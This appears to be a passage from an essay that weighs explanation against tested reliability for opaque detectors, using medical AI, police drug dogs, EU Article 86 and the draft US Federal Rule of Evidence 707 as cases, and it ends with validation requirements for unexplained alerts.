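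Testing can miss a dangerous flaw in a detector. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system learned readable rules from the same data, including one that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A detector that used this pattern to send patients with asthma home would have put them in danger.

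Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the asthma rule, because those patients would have received the same care. The researchers decided not to use the network, since it might have learned that rule and others like it that nobody could see. Defenders of tested reliability can answer that the researchers tested whether the network predicted deaths under existing care, when they should have tested whether patients did well when it chose their care. That answer is sound, but the better test would have put the asthma patients at risk, while someone who could read the rule found the danger without a trial.

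In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that an explanation added to an opaque model can't match it in every case, because then it would be the same model. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also disputes that a readable model has to be less accurate. Three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences could predict who would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool that US courts use. She argues that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable.

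The main reply to Rudin is that her best examples start from inputs that already have names, such as the number of earlier offences, while pixels have none. Restricting models to named concepts did not lower accuracy on knee grades, but it did on unfamiliar skin lesions. Rudin also co-authored *AsymMirai*, whose simpler breast cancer model was less accurate than Mirai. Even if an equally accurate readable model exists for mammograms, hospitals need a policy for the years before anyone finds it.

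Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) share Rudin's distrust of added explanations, but the remedy they prefer is for developers to validate systems thoroughly, including on patients from elsewhere. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, they accept that explanation methods can help describe how a system behaves over many cases, but doubt that these methods can justify a decision about one patient. A heat map over an X-ray shows which region mattered but not what about it mattered, so the doctor has to guess, and probably picks whatever seems medically sensible. This may make a wrong verdict more convincing.

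The high rates of wrong evidence among face-forgery detectors support Ghassemi and colleagues' doubts about explanations of single decisions. But someone has to suspect what might go wrong before a validation study can test for it. DeGrave and colleagues learned from outside data that something was wrong with their COVID-19 detectors, but they needed explanation methods to find out what. Ghassemi and colleagues can accept this use because developers were examining a system, and no doctor was relying on a heat map to treat a patient.

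### Reasons owed to the person affected

All of these arguments treat reasons as a means of avoiding errors. Brennan-Marquez (2017), in *"Plausible Cause"*, argues that reasons have another purpose when the state uses force. Until recently, asking the police for an explanation was also the best way to check that they were probably right, so nobody had to decide whether the explanation or the accuracy mattered. A machine that predicts accurately without giving reasons would provide accuracy without an explanation. In his view, the police would still owe an explanation, because a judge has to decide whether the facts are an acceptable basis for intruding on someone, as well as whether they predict crime. An accurate prediction might rest on the person's religion, for example, and the judge can't rule that out if nobody can state what the prediction rests on.

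This argument doesn't depend on AI making mistakes, so better validation can't resolve it. It also applies to unnamed cues more directly than the medical arguments do. A police detector could use a forbidden characteristic without anyone noticing, as networks can recognise race in X-rays. Kim and colleagues' method of removing a characteristic and measuring the loss would answer part of a judge's question, without putting the rest of the detector's cues into words.

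The main reply is that the law already accepts accurate alerts without reasons, such as the drug dog's in *Harris*, and that the reasons police officers give are not always the ones they acted on. Minzner (*Putting Probability Back into Probable Cause*, 2009) argued that judges should also consider how often an officer's earlier searches had found evidence. An officer who gives fluent reasons but rarely finds anything would then be less credible than one with a good record. A supporter of Brennan-Marquez could answer that a dog is a special case, because everyone knows what it is trained to smell and nobody has a right to carry illegal drugs. A system that scores people as suspicious has no such limit on what it responds to.

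### What the law required by late 2026

European law gives some people a right to an explanation. In case C-203/22, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, in a form that an ordinary person can understand. A complex formula doesn't meet that standard, but telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the outcome may. If the company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs both sides' interests.

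An explanation of what would have changed a decision can be faithful even if the system is opaque, because a company can rerun the system with, for example, a higher income and report the result. But such an explanation is useful only when the inputs are things a person can name, such as income. Telling someone that their photograph would have counted as genuine with slightly different pixel values would not help them, even though it would be accurate.

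The case concerned fully automated decisions under the EU's data protection law. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but not to critical infrastructure. According to the text in *EU AI Act*, people seriously affected by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. An authority might satisfy this wording by explaining how much weight an official gave to an alert, without explaining the alert itself.

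It has become unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, was in force by the end of July 2026 and moved the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the delay applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so people may find the right hard to use before December 2027.

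In the United States, an expert witness who relies on AI already has to show that the method is reliable, under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when the person presenting the result only ran the software. The committee that drafts these rules proposed Rule 707 to cover that case, and published it for comment in August 2025. After mixed comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule, its chair reports in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). It rewrote the draft and asked technical experts for advice. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is needed.

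The rule's prospects look poor. The American Bar Association opposes it as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

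The rewritten draft is still the most direct official attempt to weigh explanation against testing. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. If nobody can, the accompanying note advises judges to find in most cases that reliability hasn't been established. But the note allows an exception if an expert describes how the system was trained and validation studies show a low error rate. Unlike a certified dog, which starts with a presumption in its favour, an unexplained detector would therefore start at a disadvantage that good test results could overcome.

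Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes another solution, which Solum (2026) recommends in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend this ban and its exceptions to statements by AI. Furman reports that the committee is doubtful about relying on existing hearsay law, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin answers that the exceptions already help judges decide which statements are trustworthy enough to admit.

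### Tests before relying on an unexplained alert

The dog experiments, the draft rule and the arguments for tested reliability lead to much the same practical requirements. The test cases need labels from a source other than the detector and the people who use it. In the example with 10,000 cars, the police log would contain 585 alerts and 90 finds. If the dog had missed half of the drugs instead of a tenth, the log would contain 545 alerts and 50 finds, but it would not show that 50 loaded cars had driven away. Only an examiner who knows where the drugs are can count the misses. Nobody near the dog should know where they are, which is why DeChant and colleagues had the judge face the wall in some of their searches.

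The cases should also resemble those the detector will encounter in use, and come from outside its training data. *Canine Olfaction* describes dogs that had learned to detect potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives. When researchers tested them on four explosive mixtures containing it, 87% of the dogs missed at least one. The note to draft Rule 707 includes similar questions about whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to the system.

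Outside data can contain the same shortcut as the training data, so testers have to look for shortcuts separately. An editorial, *Working Dogs*, describes medical detection dogs whose performance suddenly dropped. Their trainers found that some urine samples had been in contact with a dipstick, a paper strip for chemical tests, and that this difference had been helping the dogs. Testers can check image detectors for shortcuts by re-encoding real and fake images in the same way. They can also apply Lit and colleagues' design more generally, by presenting the suspected cue without the target and counting the alerts.

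An operator then needs the false alarm rate at the threshold they will use, and an estimate of how common the target is. Showing that a false alarm rate is low takes many negative cases. To be 95% confident that a dog's rate is below 0.9%, the level at which half of the alerts in the example are true, an examiner would need the dog to check about 330 drug-free cars without a false alert. That is more than a day's training exercise can provide, though a year of careful records might be enough.

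These results no longer hold once the test conditions change. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine dogs found significantly fewer targets with a second handler than with their first, and three of them didn't work for the second handler at all. A police handler quoted in *Insights from the field* contrasts this with a gun, which fires the same way for anyone. Developers also have to retest a probe whenever they retrain the model it monitors, because the probe takes its input from that model's activations. Image detectors need new tests when new generators appear.

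Finally, the consequences of an alert should depend on how often alerts are wrong. Aldo's alert led to a search, and prosecutors charged Harris because of the pills, which anyone could examine. Requiring such evidence protects people from being convicted on a dog's mistake, but not from the search, which 495 innocent drivers in the example would undergo. If a second detector with the same error rates also alerted, the chance that the car contains drugs would rise from 15% to 77%, but only if the two detectors' mistakes were independent. Two dogs with the same suspicious handler would not meet that condition, and neither would two image detectors that had both learned to treat compression as a sign of authenticity.
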